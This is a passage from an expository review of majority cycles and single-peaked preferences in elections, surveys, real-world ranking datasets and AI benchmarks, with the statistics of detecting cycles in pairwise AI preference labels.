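The cycle column includes some inconsistent results that involve ties. None of these cycles exists in the full survey, so all are apparent cycles, and they disappear quickly as the sample grows. Samples that give a consistent but wrong order are far more common. A sample of three German voters had a 2% chance of producing a cycle and a 52% chance of producing a clear winner other than the full survey's winner.

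The size of the margins explains the difference between the two countries. In the American survey, Clinton led Dole by 25 percentage points, and Dole led Perot by 14. In the German survey, the two largest parties were only 2 points apart, so even samples of 2,000 often ranked them in the wrong order. When a group largely agrees, a very small sample can often recover its order. Among French respondents in 1988 who identified as Communists, 53% held the same ranking of three presidential candidates. Samples of three people recovered the group's full order 77% of the time and produced no cycles in 10,000 draws.

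A sample can get the order wrong without containing a cycle, so the absence of cycles is weak evidence that the order is right.

### Ranked ballots in the United States and Scotland

Researchers can count every ballot in a ranked-choice election, where voters number the candidates in order of preference, so they don't need to rely on a sample. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, analysed 182 elections for a single office. They left out elections where one candidate had a majority of first choices, since that candidate is always the Condorcet winner. Only one of the 182 elections, or about 0.5%, had no Condorcet winner. Including the 100 or more elections they left out would lower the rate to less than 0.4%.

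The exception was a 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. Among the three leading candidates, Arab beat Gordon by 4,324 votes to 4,099, Gordon beat Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. The votes contain a cycle, but the voters' preferences may not, because Minneapolis allows voters to rank only three candidates. Of the three leading candidates, 822 people ranked only Gordon, and some of them may have run out of space. Worlobah led Arab by 19 votes, so if Arab had been ahead by 20 among those people, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

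A second case occurred in a 2022 election for school director in Oakland, California. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes it as the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate. Some voters still ranked only one, and the analysis assumes they were indifferent among the rest.

Larger collections give similar rates. *BallotRank* (2026), a paper proposing a new voting method, finds no Condorcet winner in 2 of 538 elections in the United States (0.4%) and 14 of 1,070 local elections in Scotland (1.3%). *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) finds none in 13 of 1,171 ranked-ballot elections (1.1%), most of which filled more than one seat. These collections probably overlap, so adding their totals could count some elections twice.

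The Scottish elections differ from the American ones in ways that could make cycles more common. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) explains that nearly all of them elect several councillors at once, and that voters can rank as few candidates as they like. The wards are also small. About 3,100 people voted in Buckie in 2017, one of the elections the paper examines in detail, and with so few votes, a few dozen voters can reverse a close result.

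### Cycles reported in Denmark and the United States

Barbaro and Kurella identify two national elections in the earlier literature that probably had a cycle. Kurrild-Klitgaard reported the first, Denmark's 1994 election, in 2008, and Potthoff and Munger analysed the second, the 2016 US presidential election, in 2021. Barbaro and Kurella cannot confirm or refute either case with their own data. The surveys they use began in 1996, and for most US presidential elections they asked for ratings of only two candidates, while a cycle needs at least three.

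Potthoff and Munger are themselves tentative about the American case. Their title describes Trump as "apparently" the candidate who lost to all the others and ends with the question "Condorcet winner: Not Clinton?"

Kurrild-Klitgaard had reported another Danish cycle in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (2001), in a poll about who should be prime minister. The poll asked about the politicians in pairs, as did a 2015 US poll about possible Republican presidential candidates. Song reports that the US poll showed a cycle among the top three of Jeb Bush, Chris Christie, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker. Pairwise polls are closer to AI preference data than ratings or ranked ballots are. Respondents comparing pairs can contradict themselves, so some of the cycle may come from inconsistent individuals. Sampling error can also produce a cycle if any of the majorities is small.

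Ratings, by contrast, cannot record a cycle within one person's preferences. The low rates of majority cycles in the large studies therefore apply to people whose preferences the rating method has made consistent. The random-noise check relaxes this restriction only slightly, because each respondent's altered ratings still produce a consistent ranking.

### How definitions and the choice of options affect the rate

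The treatment of ties can determine whether an election has a Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella cite Desai and Kalandrakis (2025), who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that the vast majority had no strict Condorcet winner, although every one had a party that qualified under a weaker definition. Different treatment of indifferent voters could produce a gap like this. The largest of the three Dutch majorities is only about 40% of the sample, so a rule that required more than half of all respondents would leave all three contests undecided. Two elections in Barbaro and Kurella's lists, Slovenia in 1996 and Hong Kong in 2012, have joint winners, presumably because of ties.

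Surveys that list at most nine parties also omit minor ones, and cycles seem most likely among minor options. Regenwetter and colleagues observe that the few cycles in earlier studies tended to involve low-ranked options that voters could not easily tell apart. The German data fit this pattern, since all 206 cycles fell outside the top three. Because parliamentary surveys compare whole parties, they also cannot show cycles among individual candidates in a district or among the policies a government might adopt.

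Parties narrow the choice before anyone votes. They select candidates, drop unpopular proposals and take positions that voters can recognise as left or right. Regenwetter and colleagues similarly point out that institutions and culture often reduce many possibilities to a few. A low cycle rate among the remaining options is weak evidence about the rate among those removed. This matters for any comparison with AI because a language model's responses don't go through a similar process before raters see them.

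Data from outside politics give mixed evidence on how much this selection matters. Song describes work by Mattei on Netflix ratings, which compared randomly chosen films three at a time and kept the triples that more than 350 people had rated. Only about 0.05% of these triples were cyclic, although no party had chosen the films. But *BallotRank* found a Condorcet winner in only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service, and *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found one in 86% of its elections, which include sports results and rankings of cities. Some polls and elections lacked a winner because of ties, which are common when few people vote, so the shares without a winner cannot be read as cycle rates.

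## How far real preferences are from single-peaked

Majority cycles are rare in elections. Single-peaked preferences make a cycle impossible, but single-peaked profiles are also very rare, so they can't explain most of the elections without cycles. Citing a 2017 review by Mattei and Walsh, Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, a widely used public library of preference data, contained no single-peaked profiles of complete rankings.

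The Netflix ratings mentioned earlier show the same thing. About 0.05% of the sets of three films had a majority cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* cites related work by Mattei, who found that only 0.03% of sets of three or four films were single-peaked. Nearly all real profiles have no majority cycle but are not single-peaked either, so the useful questions are how close they come to being single-peaked and whether that closeness explains the lack of cycles.

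### Why a yes-or-no test is too strict

Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2017), in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, give an example of how fragile single-peakedness is. Suppose many people rank four options A, B, C, D and many others rank them D, C, B, A. The profile is single-peaked, but only if the options lie on the line in the order A, B, C, D. If one more person votes A, B, D, C, swapping only the last two options of the first ranking, the profile is no longer single-peaked, because C lies between B and D on that line and this person ranks it below both.

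The more people vote, the more likely somebody is to cast a ballot that breaks single-peakedness. With three options, a profile is single-peaked if there is an option that nobody ranks last. Under impartial culture, this is true of 78% of panels of three people, 38% of panels of five, 5% of panels of ten and fewer than one in 60,000 panels of thirty. The result of a yes-or-no test for single-peakedness therefore depends more on the size of the group than on how its members think.

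### Measuring the distance

Graded measures show how much of a profile would have to change to make it single-peaked. Erdélyi and colleagues compare several of them on a profile with five options. One hundred people rank the options A, B, C, D, E, and another hundred rank them in reverse. Of the other two people, one ranks them A, B, C, E, D and the other ranks them E, D, C, A, B. The table shows the results for this profile and for a version in which 50 people, instead of one, give each of the last two rankings.

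| Measure | One of each stray ballot | Fifty of each |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest voters to delete | 2 of 202 | 100 of 300 |
| Largest share of people who fit one line | 99% | 67% |
| Fewest options to delete | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fewest swaps of neighbouring options | 2 | 100 |
| Fewest lines needed so that everyone fits one | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows give the same information, since the people who remain after the deletions are the largest group who fit one line. Deleting voters makes sense if a few people misunderstood the question or have unusual views. Deleting options makes sense if some of them don't belong on the line, such as a new party that few voters can place. In this profile, the stray ballots disagree with the others about the order of D and E and the order of A and B, so one option from each pair has to be deleted. Two stray ballots out of 202 are enough to force the deletion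 of two of the five options, and 98 more stray ballots don't change that number.

Swaps are the smallest change. Each ballot that doesn't fit needs only one swap, between two options ranked next to each other. The last measure uses a separate line for each issue, to allow for people who judge the options on different issues.

The largest share of people who fit one line is the easiest of these measures to interpret, but it needs a baseline. A ranking that fits a line must put one of the line's two ends last, because a last choice in the middle would have better options on both sides. Once that option is removed, the next-to-last choice must be one of the two new ends, and so on. With $n$ options, $2^{n-1}$ of the $n!$ possible rankings therefore fit a given line, which is 67% for three options, 13% for five and 0.07% for nine. If 70% of people fit one line, that would be unremarkable with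 three options but far above the baseline with nine.

### Distances in real rankings

Sui and colleagues studied two sets of more than 10,000 ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* reports that making either set single-peaked would require deleting more than 95% of its voters. Giving different voters different lines doesn't help much, since one set needed more than 36 lines and the other more than 263.

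Elkind and colleagues report that a two-dimensional version of the condition fits many more of the same voters, between 47% and 65% in these real-world data. This version places the options on two lines. If B lies between A and a person's favourite on both lines, that person must prefer B to A. The requirement is weak enough that preferences can meet it and still produce majority cycles. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with up to four options meets it, including the standard three-voter cycle, and that three dimensions are enough for any profile with up to 16 options.

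The largest set of distances comes from Boehmer and Schaar, who collected 7,582 real-world elections for *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*. Most of the voters in these elections are not people. In the tennis data, each week's official ranking of players is one vote. In the Tour de France data, each stage is a vote that ranks the riders by their times. In the city data, each of the twelve votes ranks 216 cities on one indicator of quality of life.

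Boehmer and Schaar analysed 12 of their 25 datasets. They removed voters and options until every remaining voter ranked every remaining option, then drew 500 smaller elections of 15 options and 30 votes from each dataset. Of these 6,000 elections, 79 (1.3%) were single-peaked. All but two came from weekly rankings of fighters in the Ultimate Fighting Championship, which change little from week to week. In 78 of the 79, every vote had the same first choice. These elections are single-peaked because the votes are nearly identical, not because they spread out along a line.

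Most of the other elections are a long way from single-peaked:

| Share of elections | Options to delete (of 15) | Votes to delete (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| About 15% | 4 or fewer | 14 or fewer |
| About a quarter | 6 or fewer | 18 or fewer |
| About half | 10 or fewer | 23 or fewer |
| 99% | 12 or fewer | 27 or fewer |

Preferences over two options are always single-peaked, so at most 13 of the 15 options need to be deleted. If anything, the figures for votes make the elections look closer to single-peaked than they are. Boehmer and Schaar drew the 30 votes with replacement, so the same vote can appear several times, and in the elections furthest from single-peaked, the votes that remain after deletion seem to be copies of one another.

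The distance also depends on what counts as a voter. The Spotify data rank songs by how often people listened to them. When the voters are the days of a month in one country, deleting five or fewer songs makes half of the elections single-peaked. When the voters are different countries on the same day, making an election single-peaked always requires deleting at least 9 of the 15 songs or at least 21 of the 30 votes.

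Yet 86% of the 6,000 elections have a Condorcet winner. Another 8% have an option that ties with at least one rival but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to some other option, so there must be a cycle. Some of the other elections could also have cycles among lower-ranked options, so at least 6% of all the elections have a cycle.

City rankings are the exception. Only 37% of them have a Condorcet winner, and another 28% have an option that loses to none but ties with at least one. In the other 35%, every option loses to some other option, so there must be a cycle. The indicators often rank cities in conflicting orders, since big cities tend to have better healthcare but more pollution. When votes oppose each other like this, the majorities are narrow, and the remaining votes can easily create a cycle.

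### Surveys of opinions and values

Discussion might lead people to see an issue in the same terms, and so bring their preferences closer to a common line, even if they still disagree about which option is best. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used data from deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public answers questions about an issue, discusses it in small groups with balanced briefing materials, and then answers again. They measured the largest share of participants whose preferences were single-peaked along the same line. This share tended to rise after discussion. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention, and more among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

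Whether a survey of values can be used to study cycles and single-peakedness depends largely on the format of its questions. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries to choose the most important and second most important of four national goals (maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech). Each answer settles five of the six pairs of goals, leaving open only the order of the two that the person didn't choose, so a researcher with the individual answers could look for majority cycles. The answers also allow a rough test of single-peakedness, because if preferences are single-peaked, a person's top two goals must be next to each other on the line. Random answers would pass this test about half the time. Published tables that give only the share of people who put each goal first are not enough for either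 purpose.

Another question in the same survey asks people to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home. These answers can never produce a cycle, because they show only that a person prefers the chosen qualities to the others. One quality therefore beats another exactly when more people choose it, so the majority ranking follows the number of people who choose each quality. Because the format rules out cycles, their absence in such data is no evidence about people's values.

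Some surveys test whether each person's preferences are single-peaked. Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, asked 469 people in France to answer two questions about policy priorities on numerical scales, and then to answer the same questions 19 more times under constraints. In each round, the two answers were multiplied by set weights and had to add up to a fixed total, so a person could move one answer closer to what they wanted only by compromising on the other. Some rounds measured answers from the top of a scale and others from the bottom, so that people faced trade-offs from several directions.

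If a person has an ideal pair of answers, their choices in every round should point towards it. Seror measured the largest share of the 19 rounds that a single ideal point could explain, which averaged 82%. The median respondent's choices narrowed the ideal point down to less than 1% of all possible answers. The test checks a necessary but not sufficient condition for single-peaked preferences, so some of these people may fit less well than the figure suggests.

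This is good evidence that many people have something like an ideal answer, but not that they all order the answers along the same line, because the test covers one person at a time. The two questions also create two dimensions, and majority cycles can still occur when everyone has an ideal point in two dimensions.

### Opposite rankings cancel

If so few profiles are close to single-peaked, something else must explain why cycles are rare. Part of the explanation is that opposite rankings cancel out in a majority vote. A person who ranks three options A, B, C and a person who ranks them C, B, A disagree about every pair, so removing both leaves every margin the same. A population can therefore contain many people whose rankings don't fit the single-peaked order without affecting the result, as long as about as many people hold the opposite rankings.

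In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker condition than single-peakedness, called value restriction. As Elkind and colleagues define it, a profile is value-restricted if every triple of options contains one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks third. Single-peaked profiles qualify because nobody ranks the middle option of a triple third. A value-restricted profile with an odd number of voters has no majority cycles. Any more permissive rule that restricts only which rankings people may hold, and not how many people hold each one, allows some cycles even when the number of voters is odd.

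But value restriction is also easy to violate. Three people are enough if they rank some triple A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, even if a million others agree with one another. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, only 383 of the 6,000 elections (about 6%) are value-restricted, while 86% have a Condorcet winner.

The net form of the condition applies the same test after opposite rankings have cancelled. Here is an example with 100 people who hold all six possible rankings:

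| Ranking | People | Opposite ranking | People | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 28 | C, B, A | 14 | 14 with A, B, C |
| A, C, B | 17 | B, C, A | 15 | 2 with A, C, B |
| B, A, C | 14 | C, A, B | 12 | 2 with B, A, C |

The full profile is not value-restricted, because at least 12 people hold each of the six possible rankings. It is also barely closer to single-peaked than random rankings would be. Each option is ranked last by at least 29 people, so no ordering of the options along a line fits more than 71% of people, compared with 67% for random rankings. But after opposite rankings are cancelled, none of the 18 people left ranks A last, so the net profile is value-restricted and there can be no cycle. The full count confirms this, with A beating B by 57 to 43, B beating C by 57 to 43, and A beating C by 59 to 41.

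The general rule for three options takes only a little algebra. Let $x$ be the number of people who rank the options A, B, C minus the number who rank them C, B, A. Let $y$ be the number with B, C, A minus the number with A, C, B, and let $z$ be the number with C, A, B minus the number with B, A, C. The three leads are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A over B} &= x - y + z,\\
\text{B over C} &= x + y - z,\\
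\text{C over A} &= -x + y + z.
\end{aligned}
$$

The options form a cycle in this direction only if all three leads are positive, which requires $x$, $y$ and $z$ to be positive and each to be smaller than the other two combined. (For a cycle in the opposite direction, all the signs are reversed.) If $x$, $y$ and $z$ don't all have the same sign, the net profile is value-restricted. In the 60/20/20 population described earlier, $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all positive, but there is no cycle because 60 is more than 20 plus 20, so the largest group's preference wins on every pair.

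The rule also shows that a profile can be almost perfectly single-peaked and still have a cycle. Suppose 49 people rank the options A, B, C, another 49 rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. With B in the middle of the line, 98% of the rankings are single-peaked. But A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49. This population has a cycle even though it is closer to single-peaked than the 71% single-peaked population, which has none.

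Being close to single-peaked does limit how strong a cycle can be. In this example, anyone who prefers both C to A and A to B must rank B last, and so doesn't fit the line. The share of people in both majorities is at least the sum of the two margins. In any cycle of three options, two of the margins therefore add up to no more than the share of people who don't fit. Here the margins are one percentage point each and 2% of people don't fit, so this cycle is as strong as it could be.

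When more people don't fit, the limit is too loose to explain much. In the Dutch survey discussed earlier, about four fifths of the respondents with a single least favourite party fit the line with D66 in the middle. The remaining fifth would allow a cycle with two margins of nearly ten points each, far wider than the actual margins. The way the other rankings balanced one another must also have mattered.

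### Benchmark scores as voters

AI benchmarks provide complete rankings if each way of scoring a model counts as a voter. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) did this with scores from HELM, a project that evaluates language models. The scores cover 22 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Four of the six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how strictly the model's answer must match the correct one. The other two measure efficiency, based on how long the model takes and how much text it produces.

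Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, and checked the resulting profile for each subject. In 41% of the 3,486 combinations, the profile was single-peaked on all 57 subjects. Taking each subject separately, 69% of profiles were single-peaked, about twice the 35% expected from random rankings. Most of this agreement comes from metrics that are nearly copies of one another, as the results for sets of three metrics show:

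| Metrics | Single-peaked profiles (%) | Profiles without a cycle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39 | 99.94 |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79 | 80.84 |

When two of the three metrics rank the models almost identically, they decide nearly every pairwise vote, so a cycle is almost impossible whatever the third metric prefers. Cycles become common only when all three metrics measure different things. On the formal logic questions, for example, the rankings form the standard three-voter cycle: accuracy ranks the models GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5; speed ranks them Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4; and brevity ranks them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5.

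With accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters, 16% of profiles had no model that beat all the others. Random rankings of the same sets of models would give about 11%. These three metrics conflict more than unrelated ones would, presumably because the more accurate models tend to be slower. Whether a cycle appears also depends on the test questions. When Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions for profiles without a cycle, on average about 6% of the new samples had a cycle.

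Two other benchmark collections, which compare conventional machine-learning methods on three metrics, are much further from single-peaked. In PMLB, where the metrics are accuracy and two kinds of robustness, only 7 of 63 datasets gave a single-peaked profile, but 51 had no cycle and 60 had a Condorcet winner. In OpenML, where the metrics are accuracy and two running times, none of 80 datasets gave a single-peaked profile, 40 had no cycle and 61 had a Condorcet winner. The other 24% of OpenML datasets had no Condorcet winner, which is about the rate expected if three voters ranked seven options at random.

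These results show that a panel's cycle rate depends heavily on whether its members judge by the same criterion. Three raters who all look for accuracy should rarely produce a cycle, but three who value accuracy, brevity and tone respectively could produce cycles often. Because the results come from benchmark metrics rather than people, they can't show whether people's preferences about AI responses are single-peaked.

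### What pairwise labels leave out

Most AI preference data consist of separate comparisons by different people, which can't show how close the raters' preferences are to single-peaked. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations. In one, all six rankings of three options are equally common. In the other, half the people rank the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so even unlimited pairwise labels couldn't distinguish them. Yet everyone in the second population has single-peaked preferences on the same line, while only two thirds of the first do on any one line.

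One more kind of question would tell them apart. Ouaguenouni and colleagues propose recording how often people put each option first in sets of three or more. For three options, this is enough to calculate how many people rank each one last:

$$P(\text{B last}) = 1 - P(B \succ A) - P(B \succ C) + P(\text{B first}).$$

In the evenly mixed population, a third of people put B first, so a third put it last. In the divided population, nobody puts B first, so nobody puts it last either, and B belongs in the middle of the line. Having raters sometimes choose the best of three responses, as well as the better of two, would therefore be enough to measure how far a triple is from single-peaked, without any complete rankings.

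## Why a few labels per pair cannot separate cycles from noise

In most AI preference data, each pair of responses has a single label, and different people may have judged the different pairs. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and three randomly drawn people each judge one pair. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the chances that a label favours A over B, B over C and A over C. The labels form a loop if they favour A over B, B over C and C over A, or if all three go the other way, so

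$$P(\text{apparent cycle}) = ab(1-c) + (1-a)(1-b)c = ab + c(1-a-b).$$

If 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C, the population has no cycle. Yet the formula gives 0.49 − 0.28, so 21% of triples look cyclic. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the population has a cycle ($c$ is now 0.4), and 28% of triples look cyclic. A triple is therefore only a third more likely to look cyclic in the second population than in the first.

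Labels that don't form a loop may still be wrong. In the first population, the labels give a consistent but incorrect order 45% of the time, more than twice as often as they form a loop. Regenwetter and colleagues found the same pattern in small samples of voters.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of margins. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the amounts by which $a$, $b$ and $1-c$ exceed one half, with negative values if they fall short. Then

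$$P(\text{apparent cycle}) = \tfrac{1}{4} + xy + yz + zx.$$

If every pair is evenly split, the rate is 25%. In a population cycle, $x$, $y$ and $z$ all have the same sign, so the rate is always above 25%. Without a population cycle, the rate can be above or below 25%.

### Populations without a cycle can exceed 25%

Whether the rate can exceed 25% without a cycle depends on how strongly the three majorities constrain one another. *On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) sets out the main versions of such a constraint, known as stochastic transitivity. When the options are named so that $a$ and $b$ are both at least one half, weak stochastic transitivity requires $c$ to be at least one half too. The moderate version requires $c$ to be at least as large as the smaller of $a$ and $b$, and the strong version requires it to be at least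 as large as the larger. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong version because the gap between A's score and C's is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

Since $1-a-b$ is zero or negative, a larger $c$ means fewer loops. Under strong transitivity, the highest rate therefore occurs when $c$ equals the larger of $a$ and $b$. If that is $a$, the formula becomes

$$ab + a(1-a-b) = a(1-a),$$

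which is never more than 25%. Under moderate transitivity the same steps give $b(1-b)$, where $b$ is the smaller of the two, so the limit is again 25%.

Weak transitivity allows a higher rate of loops. In the 60/20/20 population described earlier, $a$ and $b$ are 0.8 and $c$ is 0.6, so 28% of triples form a loop, the same rate as in the population cycle with 60% majorities. Because the names A, B and C are arbitrary, three labels show only whether there is a loop. We therefore couldn't tell the two populations apart even with an unlimited number of such triples.

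The share of triples that look cyclic rises to about 31% in the population that Tsetlin and colleagues describe, where A barely beats C. This is the highest share that a population of consistent people can produce without a majority cycle. If individuals can contradict themselves, the limit is 50%.

### What an average rate can show

Even with many triples, very different datasets can have the same average share of triples that look cyclic. The average would be 21% if every triple had three 70% majorities and no cycle. It would also be 21% if 84% of triples were pure coin flips and the other 16% were unanimous, again with no cycles, or if 75% of triples had population cycles with 60% majorities and the other 25% were unanimous.

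Measuring how often raters agree doesn't separate the first two cases. In both, two people who label the same pair agree 58% of the time on average.

Some studies compare the observed cycle rate with the 25% expected from coin flips. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* used this benchmark to test whether female fish choose consistently among three males. For majority preferences, a rate below 25% shows that not every pair is evenly split, but many triples could still have population cycles, as in the third case.

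A population cycle produces loops more than 25% of the time, so the share of triples with population cycles must be less than four times the average apparent rate. An apparent rate of 2% means that fewer than 8% of triples have a population cycle, while at a rate of 21% the share could be anywhere from zero to almost 84%.

High averages are less informative. An average above 25% shows that some triples violate moderate transitivity, but only an average above 31% shows that some have population cycles. The highest possible average is 33%, reached when every triple has the standard cyclic population. These limits assume consistent people, independent labels and enough triples to measure the average accurately. One label per pair can therefore show that cycles are rare, but hardly ever that they are common.

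### Adding labels

With several independent labels per pair, the same formula applies if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the chances that the majority of the labels favours each option. If 70% of people prefer one response, the majority of five labels will favour it 84% of the time. When all three pairs have this 70–30 split, the rate of apparent cycles is 0.837 × 0.163, or about 14%. The table gives the percentage of triples that look cyclic for the two populations from the start of this section.

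| Labels per pair | No cycle, 70% majorities | Population cycle, 60% majorities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 28 |
| 3 | 17 | 32 |
| 5 | 14 | 35 |
| 15 | 5 | 50 |
| 25 | 2 | 61 |
| 101 | about 0 | 94 |

Five labels per pair means fifteen labels per triple, far more than most AI datasets have, and one in seven triples without a cycle still looks cyclic. Narrower majorities produce more false cycles. If all three majorities are 55% and there is no cycle, 24% of triples look cyclic with five labels per pair, and 13% do with 101.

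Adding labels can at first make the estimate of the cycle rate worse. In Tsetlin and colleagues' example, going from one label per pair to five raises the apparent rate from about 31% to about 41%, because the majority between A and C is still close to a coin flip.

### How many labels a cycle needs

To establish a majority, a researcher has to rule out an even split. The share of $n$ labels that favour an option has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the share must be at least 1.645 standard errors above one half. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the true share must be another 0.842 standard errors above that. A 55% majority therefore needs

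$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842) \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 620$$

labels. The number depends on the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples it.

A cycle requires three such findings, because reversing any one of the majorities would remove it. With 620 labels on each pair and three 55% majorities, the chance that all three tests pass is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Raising that chance to 80% requires each test to have a 93% chance of passing, which takes about 960 labels per pair, or nearly 2,900 for the triple.

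| Size of each majority | Labels to establish one majority | Labels per pair to establish a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,500 | 24,000 |
| 55% | 620 | 960 |
| 60% | 150 | 240 |
| 67% | 54 | 82 |

The last row is the easiest case that consistent people can produce, because the three majorities in a cycle among them can't all be above two thirds.

When the majorities differ in size, the number of labels needed depends mostly on the narrowest one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a cycle among three text-to-image models, based on human judgments pooled over many prompts. The three majorities are 52%, 52% and 51%, and the paper gives no significance test. If those were the true shares, an 80% chance of confirming the cycle would require about 15,500 comparisons per pair. For three other datasets, Gharat and colleagues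 required only one comparison per pair of models, so some of the preferences they report could rest on a single label.

### Tests for a single triple

The simplest test is to conclude there is a cycle only if all three majorities are significant. For one triple, a researcher can test each one at the 5% level without correcting for making three tests. If there is no cycle, at least one of the supposed majorities doesn't exist, and the chance of finding it significant is at most 5%. A researcher who searches many triples does need a correction.

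With five labels per pair, the test can establish a majority at the 5% level only if all five agree, because an evenly split population would produce five labels for a given option about 3% of the time. In the population cycle with 60% majorities, all three pairs would have unanimous labels for the majority option in only about one in 2,100 triples. Failing to find significant cycles in such data is therefore almost guaranteed and is not evidence that they are absent.

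To show that there is no cycle, a researcher needs a test that starts from the opposite assumption. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, assumes that weak transitivity fails and asks whether the labels contradict this. For each of the two possible cycles, the test adds up the evidence from every pair whose labels lean against it. A pair on which a share $s$ of $n$ labels favours one option contributes

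$$2n\left[s\ln(2s) + (1-s)\ln(2(1-s))\right].$$

The test statistic is the smaller of the two totals, and the test rejects a cycle at the 5% level when this statistic exceeds 4.23. Suppose 21 of 30 labels favour A over B, 21 of 30 favour B over C, and 21 of 30 favour A over C. Only the last pair contradicts the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, so the total for that cycle is 4.9. The other two pairs contradict the reverse cycle, for a total of 9.9. The smaller total, 4.9, exceeds 4.23, so the researcher can conclude that there is no cycle.

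With three 55% majorities and no cycle, the test needs about 840 labels per pair for an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion.

Toyoda simulated the test with 100 to 900 labels per pair. It wrongly ruled out a cycle about 5% of the time in the hardest case, where two pairs are exactly tied and the third is unanimous. The test requires the same number of labels on every pair, and Toyoda leaves sparse or uneven data to future work.

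A Bayesian test gives a probability instead of a verdict. *Evaluating Manifest Monotonicity Using Bayes Factors* explains, for a different kind of ordering, how to compare the probability that a condition holds before and after seeing the data. Suppose every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is equally likely at first, which gives a 25% chance of a population cycle. One label for A over B raises the chance that most people prefer A to B from 50% to 75%. If the three labels form a loop, the chance of a cycle rises to 0.75³ + 0.25³, or about 44%.

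With few labels, that answer depends mostly on how common the researcher assumed cycles to be. If the researcher allows only combinations that consistent people can produce, the chance of a cycle starts at 6%, and the same loop raises it to just 10%. If population cycles were as rare as they are in the election surveys, where 0.06% of triples were cyclic, a loop would leave the chance below 0.2%.

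Sequential tests save labels by checking the results as they arrive. Haddenhorst and colleagues designed one to test whether weak transitivity holds. It can often skip a pair, because if B beats both A and C, there is no cycle among the three, regardless of whether A or C wins their comparison. But confirming a cycle always requires the results for all three pairs.

Their guarantee holds only if every pair's margin is at least a minimum chosen in advance. With a minimum of 5 percentage points and a 5% error rate, the basic version, which uses a fixed number of labels, needs 819 labels per pair, or 2,457 for a triple. In Toyoda's simulations with two tied pairs, a sequential version wrongly ruled out a cycle far more than 5% of the time, and the error rate rose with more labels. Haddenhorst and colleagues also prove that for moderate and strong transitivity, no sequential test can keep the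 expected number of comparisons finite in every case.

A researcher who only wants to know whether there is a Condorcet winner can use fewer comparisons. *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues) describes a test that either identifies the winner or reports that none exists. The test only needs to find one option that beats all the others, or a defeat for every option. If each comparison settled a pair with certainty, comparing 15 of the 45 pairs among ten options would always be enough. Real pairs need repeated labels, and the number of labels needed again grows with the inverse square of the minimum margin. With more than three options, the test can miss cycles among the options that the winner beats.

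All these sequential methods need new raters for the same pair, so they can guide data collection but can't help with a finished dataset that has one label per pair.

### Complete rankings and separate labels

Complete rankings from the same people produce fewer false cycles than separate labels, because each person's ranking can support at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. This limit doesn't apply when different people judge each pair.

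Suppose 70% of people rank the options A, B, C and the other 30% rank them C, B, A. Each pair then has a 70% majority. If we collect one label per pair, each from a different randomly chosen person, the labels form a cycle 21% of the time. But if we collect complete rankings from any group of these people, the majorities never form a cycle, because everyone's preferences are single-peaked with B in the middle.

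In the 60/20/20 population, complete rankings reduce false cycles but don't eliminate them. Three people's rankings form a cycle 14% of the time, compared with 29% for three separate labels on each pair. But small panels with complete rankings also miss more real cycles. In the standard cyclic population, 22% of three-person panels show the cycle, compared with 42% of triples with three separate labels per pair. So cycle rates from separate labels and complete rankings are not comparable, even with the same number of votes on each pair.

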